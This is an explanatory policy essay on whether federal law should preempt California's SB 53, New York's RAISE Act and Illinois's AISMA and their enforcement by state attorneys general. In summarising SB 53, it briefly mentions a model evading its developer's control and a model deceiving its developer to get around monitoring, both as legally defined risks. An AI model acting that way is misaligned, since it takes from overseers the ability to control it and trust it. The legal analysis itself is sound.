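# The case for federal preemption of state attorneys general enforcing frontier AI safety laws

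## What state attorneys general can enforce against frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose and manage catastrophic risks. In each state, the attorney general takes violators to court. Advocates of federal preemption want federal law to replace these state laws and the federal government to enforce a single national rule, while opponents want enforcement to stay with the state attorneys general.

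A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including these three, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The powers vary by state. According to NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do*, they usually include bringing civil suits for the state, acting for the public in consumer protection and antitrust matters, and protecting the public's interest in charitable trusts. Most offices can also investigate.

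A state attorney general can draw on two bodies of law against a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains models at the largest scale. The first is frontier AI safety laws, which legislators wrote only for these companies and to address catastrophic risks. The second is generally applicable law, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, which covers a chatbot company just as it covers a used-car dealer.

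### SB 53 and its enforcement clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. As of early December 2026, it is the only one of the three laws in effect.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), computing power and revenue determine who has to comply. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

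The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or committing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

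A large developer's central duty is to write a safety framework, post it on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, among them:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards the company applies
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- the risks from the company's own internal use of its models

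The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It also sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts, and can be purely financial if it exceeds $1 billion. The only category that requires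 no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

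Under the enforcement clause, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general may sue to collect it. Employees who work on safety incidents have separate protections against retaliation, which they can enforce in court themselves.

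The clause does not name smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and publish a basic report with each model. It provides for only monetary penalties and gives no power to make a company delay or withdraw a model.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denied the allegation, and the attorney general's office told the magazine that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about whether the company is following it. His description is close to the text of the law, but it leaves out incident reporting.

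### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley gives both dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

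The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 word for word but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services that is closer to a regulator. The office receives incident reports and can write rules to implement the law, including additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties may grow without a new statute. SB 53 grants no comparable power. Large developers must register with the New York office, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, but the larger penalties require a suit by the attorney general. The office must consider forwarding incident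 reports to the attorney general but does not have to forward them.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (AISMA) on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. AISMA takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. A suit against a company for breaking its required framework is therefore more than a year away.

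Skipping the audit is itself a violation. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not tie the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

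| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AISMA (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of those reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
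| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

The audit and whistleblower rows follow the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The New York and Illinois laws both state that they give private citizens no right to sue over violations.

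### Generally applicable law

Attorneys general are the primary enforcers of consumer law in their states, according to NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already used laws other than SB 53 against frontier developers. In January 2026 he demanded that xAI, the maker of the Grok model, stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites criminal law and the state's civil laws. SB 53 would have been little help because its definition of catastrophe does not cover this kind of harm.

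In September 2026, California attorney general Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI over a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said he was monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta could also point to binding security commitments that OpenAI accepted when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. These include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

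New York's general law became broader on February 17, 2026. Under the FAIR Business Practices Act, the attorney general can now challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices without showing that they deceived anyone, as Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) explains. The law reaches anyone doing business in the state, wherever the business is located, according to Orrick's *New York enshrines its FAIR act to amend its general business law* (2026). The attorney general can seek injunctions, restitution and civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement Driven Regulation*. The penalty clauses of the three safety laws do not provide for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it.

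All three safety laws add to a company's existing duties without replacing any of them, so an attorney general could sue over the same conduct under both a safety law and the law that imposes the existing duty.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In *express* preemption, the text of a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. How much state law is displaced depends on the wording Congress chooses, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out about the current AI proposals.

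In *implied* preemption, courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that it displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides implied preemption into two types. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state law, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply in express preemption cases.

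There is currently little federal law on frontier safety that could preempt state laws. State AI laws generally stand unless Congress acts, despite the December 2025 executive order against them, according to a passage on the United States in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

A federal rule can be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days. If that were a ceiling, New York could no longer require them within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep its stricter deadline, but a state deadline of 30 days would be preempted. Congress would decide separately who enforces the rule. It could set a ceiling and still let state attorneys general sue under the federal standard, or it could reserve enforcement for a federal agency.

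California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois offers the same option for its whole act, provided the federal standard also requires comparable audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates state law.

Preemption proposals commonly spare generally applicable law through a savings clause, which Duke University (2022) defines as a provision limiting a federal statute's preemptive effect. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would preserve certain generally applicable state laws, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would impose a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the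 development of AI models, but not on generally applicable laws or laws on what happens after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) predicts that such a bar would most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA.

### What an attorney general would lose and keep

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and the developer releases a model without one. Under SB 53, the attorney general has a fairly simple case that the company did not comply with its own framework, and does not need to show that anyone was harmed or relied on the promise. If Congress displaced only the frontier AI safety laws and gave states no enforcement role in their place, the attorney general would have to argue that the broken promise was a deceptive or unfair business practice. That argument may well succeed and could bring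 an injunction, but it is less direct and a court might not accept it.

The case gets harder if the developer never published a framework, because there would be no promise to hold it to. General consumer law contains no obvious duty to write one, and no obvious counterpart to the Illinois audit or to the duty to report that a model has deceived its developer. The larger loss would probably be the reports and risk summaries that state officials receive under the safety laws before anyone has been hurt. Without them, officials would depend more on investigations, press accounts and whatever companies chose to disclose.

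The attorney general would keep the powers that Bonta used in the xAI matter, and could still enforce antitrust law, supervise charities and enforce any agreement a company has already signed. Little would change in how the attorney general could respond when a model already on the market harms consumers.

The line between the two kinds of law would still be open to dispute, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to be hard to draw. A consumer protection suit might demand that a company retrain a model or test it differently before release, and the company could argue that the state was in effect regulating development. A savings clause might not settle the dispute, because the Supreme Court held in a car safety case that a federal scheme can impliedly preempt state claims that the statute's express preemption clause does not cover.

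## The arguments for moving enforcement to the federal government

Advocates of preemption rarely discuss state attorneys general. Most argue that states should not write rules for AI developers at all, which would end state enforcement too. Some of their arguments also apply to enforcement, but they are not equally strong for the three frontier AI safety laws and for the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures.

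### Who makes the case

*Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein 2024), published in the legal publication Lawfare, made an early version of the case. Dean Ball was then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein taught law at the University of Minnesota. Their main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a state regulator for frontier models and required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty event or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

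Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could staff an AI safety regulator, and they warned of a patchwork of state laws. Their most fundamental objection was that one state would be choosing the whole country's trade-off between risk and progress. Most of the large AI companies are in California, where most Americans cannot vote. They wanted Congress to stop states from licensing models, setting mandatory safety standards or, in most cases, holding developers liable for what users do. They did not ask Congress to pass a federal replacement first or mention attorneys general.

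California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53 is much lighter. It doesn't require a license, and it lets each company choose its own safeguards. It isn't clear that the 2024 proposal would have applied to SB 53, except perhaps to the duty to follow a safety framework.

Ball has since moved partway toward the California approach. After a period in the Trump administration, he wrote a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years to publish a safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it with civil penalties and injunctions, and state attorneys general would have no role in enforcing it. For three years, states could not impose new disclosure duties on how developers train, evaluate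 or release models, a ban that would cover much of SB 53. States would keep their generally applicable laws.

In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that the framework requirement builds on California's law. He also relies on the common law of liability, which he wanted to restrict in 2024. His remaining disagreement with California on frontier safety is therefore largely about who makes and enforces the rule. Unlike California's law, though, his draft would let each company set its own deadlines for reporting incidents, and it has no clause expressly making it a violation for a company to depart from its framework.

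Both authors now work for frontier developers. OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Rozenshtein is on leave from the University of Minnesota and works at Anthropic, according to his biography on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*.

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and his executive order the next month targeted state AI laws of many kinds. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption in March 2025, in their comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. Google's comments singled out state laws on frontier models, while OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Meta has funded political groups that support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm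 that invests in AI companies, promotes preemption through its policy newsletter. In the firm's *Preemption explained*, guest Allon Kedem advises Congress to be explicit if it wants to displace state law.

Think-tank writers also mostly discuss state AI laws in general. Andy Jung of TechFreedom believes that federal oversight has a firm basis in policy and constitutional law, but concedes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Congress is gridlocked. Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute calls for a "unifying, preemptive statute" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), arguing that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to Albany or Sacramento setting national standards, according to the description of DC EKG's *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026).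 Free-market institutions don't oppose everything in the state laws, though. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, endorses mandated transparency as "the right starting point".

### The patchwork argument

A company that operates in many states must learn and follow each state's rules, and each attorney general may read similar rules differently. If the company cannot vary its product by state, it has to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Frontier developers face this problem because they train a model once and sell it across the country. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the combined effect of state rules to the tolls on medieval shipping along the Rhine.

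To see how much this could cost a frontier developer, suppose that one discovers a critical safety incident on March 1, 2027, when all three laws will be in force, and reports it in each state on March 20. Nobody is in imminent danger, so the ordinary deadlines apply. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days and other accounts give it as 72 hours, but a report on March 20 is late either way.

| | Report due | Recipient | Maximum penalty for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
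|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | March 16 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | March 4 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois | March 16 at the latest | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million | $3 million |

If each state counts the late report as one violation, the company faces at most $3 million in penalties. If it has already violated the New York and Illinois laws, the maximum is $7 million. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue by definition, so these totals are less than 0.6 percent and 1.4 percent of its revenue. In California, where the penalty depends on severity, a harmless delay should cost much less than the maximum.

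The penalties are therefore a weak reason for preemption, and the differences between deadlines are a slightly better one. If the company had reported on March 10, it would have been on time in California but late in New York. New York's reporting period may also start earlier, since it can begin before the developer is certain that an incident occurred. A cautious company would work to the earliest possible deadline and send much the same report to all four recipients. The strictest state would then set the deadline for everyone, as the advocates fear, but companies would only have to report sooner.

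The laws also impose similar main duties. CSIS compared six state bills with a European code of practice, a set of voluntary company pledges and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. State legislators tended to drop their most controversial provisions as the bills advanced. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, for example, would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models. CSIS suggests that SB 53 set a benchmark that later bills moved toward. Illinois's mandatory audit is the largest remaining difference.

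Very few state laws apply to frontier companies in their role as AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only a few states were debating rules for AI developers, that these rules were largely about transparency, and that no outlier state was about to set national policy across the industry. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter essay that supports preemption and defends the Great American AI Act, lists only the frontier safety laws, parts of a California law on documenting training data, and some California privacy rules as laws that regulate model development. The essay uses this list to argue that the bill would preempt little, but the same list implies that the patchwork of state laws is small.

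Few companies have to comply, either. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. That is very likely an undercount, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Even so, the companies that have to comply are among the best able to afford compliance staff. Thierer's complaint about more than a thousand state AI bills is about a different and much larger problem, mostly to do with how businesses use AI.

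Critics also doubt that the industry believes its own argument. Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that companies facing a serious threat from state laws would accept substantial federal rules to escape them. Instead, industry advocates first sought a ten-year ban on state regulation and offered no federal rules in return. This is fair evidence of their priorities in early 2025, but it doesn't show that the costs are imaginary. The argument is also weaker against Ball, whose draft offers federal transparency rules in exchange for preemption.

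California's next steps may give the advocates their best evidence. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed giving the state authority to shut down AI in an emergency, setting baseline safety standards, requiring third-party oversight and capping recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, had found that shutdown requirements had lost support. If California enacted these proposals, the laws would differ on something far more important than reporting deadlines, and Ball and Rozenshtein's objection about representation would apply almost as strongly as it originally did. A California order to shut down a model could affect users in every state, whereas a published safety framework places no burden on people in Ohio and may be useful to them.

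The patchwork argument supports a uniform rule more clearly than a single enforcer. Congress could write one standard and let state attorneys general sue under it. They might interpret the standard differently until the courts settled its meaning, but they could not add duties. The Great American AI Act draft would leave them a role in seeking penalties while allowing the federal government to step in at any time, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

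### The competence argument

In 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein questioned how a state with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales could hire people to oversee frontier AI. They added that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence. Their staffing objection concerned the regulator proposed in SB 1047, which California never created, but it may also apply to attorneys general, who may lack staff able to tell whether a developer has broken a complicated safety promise.

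Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has developed the competence argument furthest. His view carries weight because he opposes broad preemption and thinks the Great American AI Act would do more harm than good as written. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states. He expects serious regulation of advanced AI to involve national security, which in practice only the federal government can handle. Expertise takes time to build, so he wants Congress to start building it before a crisis.

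Much of Bullock's evidence concerns rulemaking. He describes xAI's safety framework as a "barebones" document that satisfies SB 53 but explains the company's practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for all frameworks. New York's new office can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies with the same rigor.

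Bullock makes a similar criticism of the Illinois audits. AISMA refers auditors to generally accepted standards and best practices but doesn't explicitly authorize any state agency to define them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditing firms to compete by being lenient. AISMA's ban on tying the fee to the result helps only a little, since a developer that dislikes one report can hire a more lenient firm the next year. Under the House draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones.

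CAISI also has technical experience that a state attorney general's office would struggle to match. According to CSIS, it has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This experience is probably the strongest argument for federal enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment, which was skeptical of preempting all state AI laws, also saw model development as the best candidate for federal regulation because of the expertise the federal government was building.

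How much expertise an enforcer needs depends on the violation. A lawyer can check online whether a developer has published a framework. Showing that an incident report was late mostly requires comparing dates, provided everyone agrees the event counted as a critical safety incident. Other duties require far more judgment to enforce, above all a developer's duty to comply with its own framework.

The complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows the difficulty. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this one had not demonstrated that ability. Fortune reported both positions. To decide who is right, an enforcer has to interpret an ambiguous document and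 then assess what the model can do. CAISI's testers would be well placed to assess the model. An attorney general could hire outside experts, as these offices do in antitrust and drug cases, but would first need enough information to see that there was a case.

SB 53 supplies only some of that information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Ziosi with Scott Singer and others, describes the law more favorably, as a system in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies check it. It still concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

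California has started to build some capacity. Bonta's office began an AI enforcement program in February 2026, and Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report, has moved from the University of Oxford to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state still has far less capacity than CAISI, but it does not need as much to pursue missing documents and late reports.

It is also doubtful that federal agencies would use their advantages. CAISI is part of a nonregulatory agency, and no federal statute requires it to police safety frameworks. Bullock is far from sure that the Commerce Department would make the work a priority, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Jung, who favors federal authority, reports that Commerce and the FTC both missed the March 2026 deadlines in the president's executive order on state AI laws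 and had still not delivered by late June. The FTC would enforce Ball's draft.

National security powers don't guarantee careful enforcement either. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. No state attorney general has a comparable power under the frontier safety laws. Bullock argues that the episode shows Congress should legislate, because officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

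His argument therefore supports building a federal regulator much more strongly than it supports removing the state enforcers. He calls it "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace only the state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting and audits with robust federal versions. His article does not support removing the state laws first and hoping for federal capacity later.

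### The incentive argument

Attorneys general are elected in most states, and many go on to seek higher office. An attorney general who sues a large technology company gets publicity at home, but if the suit delays a useful product, much of the harm may fall on residents of other states. A federal enforcer would at least answer to a national electorate.

This is a familiar worry about state attorneys general, but it is hard to find an advocate of preemption who applies it to AI. Ball and Rozenshtein do not, nor does Jung. The law scholar Kevin Frazier comes close in his House testimony when he criticizes "parochial, unneighborly state laws", but his complaint is about legislation. Ball is likewise writing about lawmakers when he suspects that some state AI bills express frustration with social media companies that states failed to regulate.

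The record gives the argument mixed support. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only one who can yet enforce a frontier AI safety law, and the industry he polices is largely in his own state. Concern for local jobs and tax revenue might just as easily make him too lenient. Bonta relied on other laws when he acted against xAI over sexual deepfakes and investigated OpenAI over a security breach. Politics may have influenced either decision, but both concerned conduct that an attorney general would ordinarily pursue.

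Actions from outside California fit the theory better. A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, and Florida has sued to halt the company's development of AI. Whatever its merits, Florida's suit is close to what the incentive argument predicts, since a single state is asking a court to stop an out-of-state developer's work. But Florida cannot sue under SB 53, which only California's attorney general can enforce, and the New York and Illinois laws were not in force. Its suit therefore has to rest on other law, and so does the subpoena for every state except possibly California. The penalty clauses in all three frontier laws also provide only for fines, so they would not authorize an order to halt development.

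A federal statute that preempted only the frontier safety laws would leave suits like Florida's largely unaffected. Congress could stop those suits only by limiting how states apply their general laws to AI developers, which most preemption proposals explicitly rule out.

A private watchdog brought the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the one prominent dispute that did invoke SB 53. No attorney general appears to have brought a penalty case under any of the three laws by early December 2026, and none could have in New York or Illinois. So far, there is no example of an attorney general either abusing a frontier AI safety law or using one well in court. Federal enforcement might be no less political, since a president can also favor some AI companies. If the federal government were the only enforcer, nobody else could bring a case that it chose not to pursue.

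## Attempts to block state laws without a federal replacement

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws without first agreeing on a federal rule to replace them. These attempts covered state AI laws in general, and most of the debate was about children, artists and discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

### The 2025 moratorium

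In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The state laws would have stayed on the books, but attorneys general could not have sued under them.

The House text would still have let states enforce laws that removed obstacles to AI, laws with criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems doing comparable work. None of these exceptions would have covered SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed four months later, because it imposes special duties on AI developers and its penalties are civil.

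Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. He argued that a similar pause would let the AI industry grow under light rules. The 1998 law was much narrower, though, because it concerned taxes and states could still write consumer protection rules for internet companies.

Senate Republicans were using a process that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't mainly about federal money. Cruz therefore had to change the House text, and he made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. His first version put a state's share of a $42 billion program at risk. A later version tied the condition to $500 million in new money, although opponents argued that its wording could still endanger existing grants.

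Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was a prominent holdout. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that spared state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. However, those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have challenged almost any of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying it did not protect the people who most needed it. She then joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

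The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by voting for a provision that was going to lose, and Cruz had plainly not changed his mind about preemption. Blackburn was not against a national rule either. She later released the first legislative text for a federal AI framework, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The vote is better evidence that a Republican Senate would not block state laws without offering federal protections in exchange. It shows almost nothing about senators' views on frontier safety. Blackburn's compromise had no exception for laws on catastrophic risk, so it would have blocked enforcement of SB 53 until 2030.

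### The attorneys general and the defense bill

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the House text. They pointed to state laws against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive election deepfakes and rent-setting algorithms, and objected that Congress offered nothing to replace them. One signer was Phil Weiser of Colorado, whose governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* recounts.

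In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose that too. They stressed scams and chatbots that harm children, and asked Congress to work with the states on federal protections. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, and the final bill did not include it.

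Attorneys general have an interest in keeping their powers, so their opposition is not surprising. The Republican signatures carry more weight because those officials were opposing a policy that their own party's president supported by November. But the letters mostly defended laws against harms that consumers already suffer, so they are weaker evidence of what the attorneys general thought about regulating frontier developers.

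### What the executive order can and cannot do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill effort failed. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot cancel a state law, because a president's policy is not federal law. An agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. In the order, Trump asks his advisers to draft a preemptive statute for Congress, which would be unnecessary if he could preempt state laws alone. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026.

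A draft of the executive order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops that passage and names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The order's instructions are still broad enough to cover SB 53.

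The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI are also narrow. They appear in the section on legislation and limit only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. Some summaries make the exceptions sound broader. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), for example, describes child safety as carved out of federal preemption efforts.

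### The five tools

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The US attorney general set it up on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. As LawAI notes in its commentary, the task force can also use any other legal basis the department finds. By December 2026, the department had joined one suit against a state AI law, in Colorado, and filed a supporting statement in another, in Minnesota.

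The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list would have no legal force, but the other agencies would use it to decide which laws to target. It must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The disclosure category most clearly threatens SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA, which mostly require disclosure. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list was more than a month overdue. Commerce still had not delivered it by late June, and it is unclear whether it has since.

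The order also uses broadband money as leverage, as Cruz had. States on the Commerce list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the part of their federal broadband grants not spent on building networks. About $21 billion remained in the program. The order relies on the federal government's power to attach conditions to its grants, but Congress sets those conditions, and an agency can add only those that the statute allows. A state could argue that its AI laws have little to do with broadband. The order seems written to address that argument, since it tells Commerce to explain how a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband projects.

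The NTIA, Commerce's telecommunications agency, postponed the funding rules in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it decided to spend part of the money on connecting more homes and businesses, and put off guidance on other uses until it knew the cost. That process could take up to 277 days, or until about June 2027, based on the periods given in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One outside estimate put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave less money to withhold. On September 30, six senators, including Republicans, pressed for the missing guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

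Even so, MultiState reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. The order also directs all agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. Such an agreement would leave the law in place but stop the attorney general from enforcing it, much as the House moratorium would have done.

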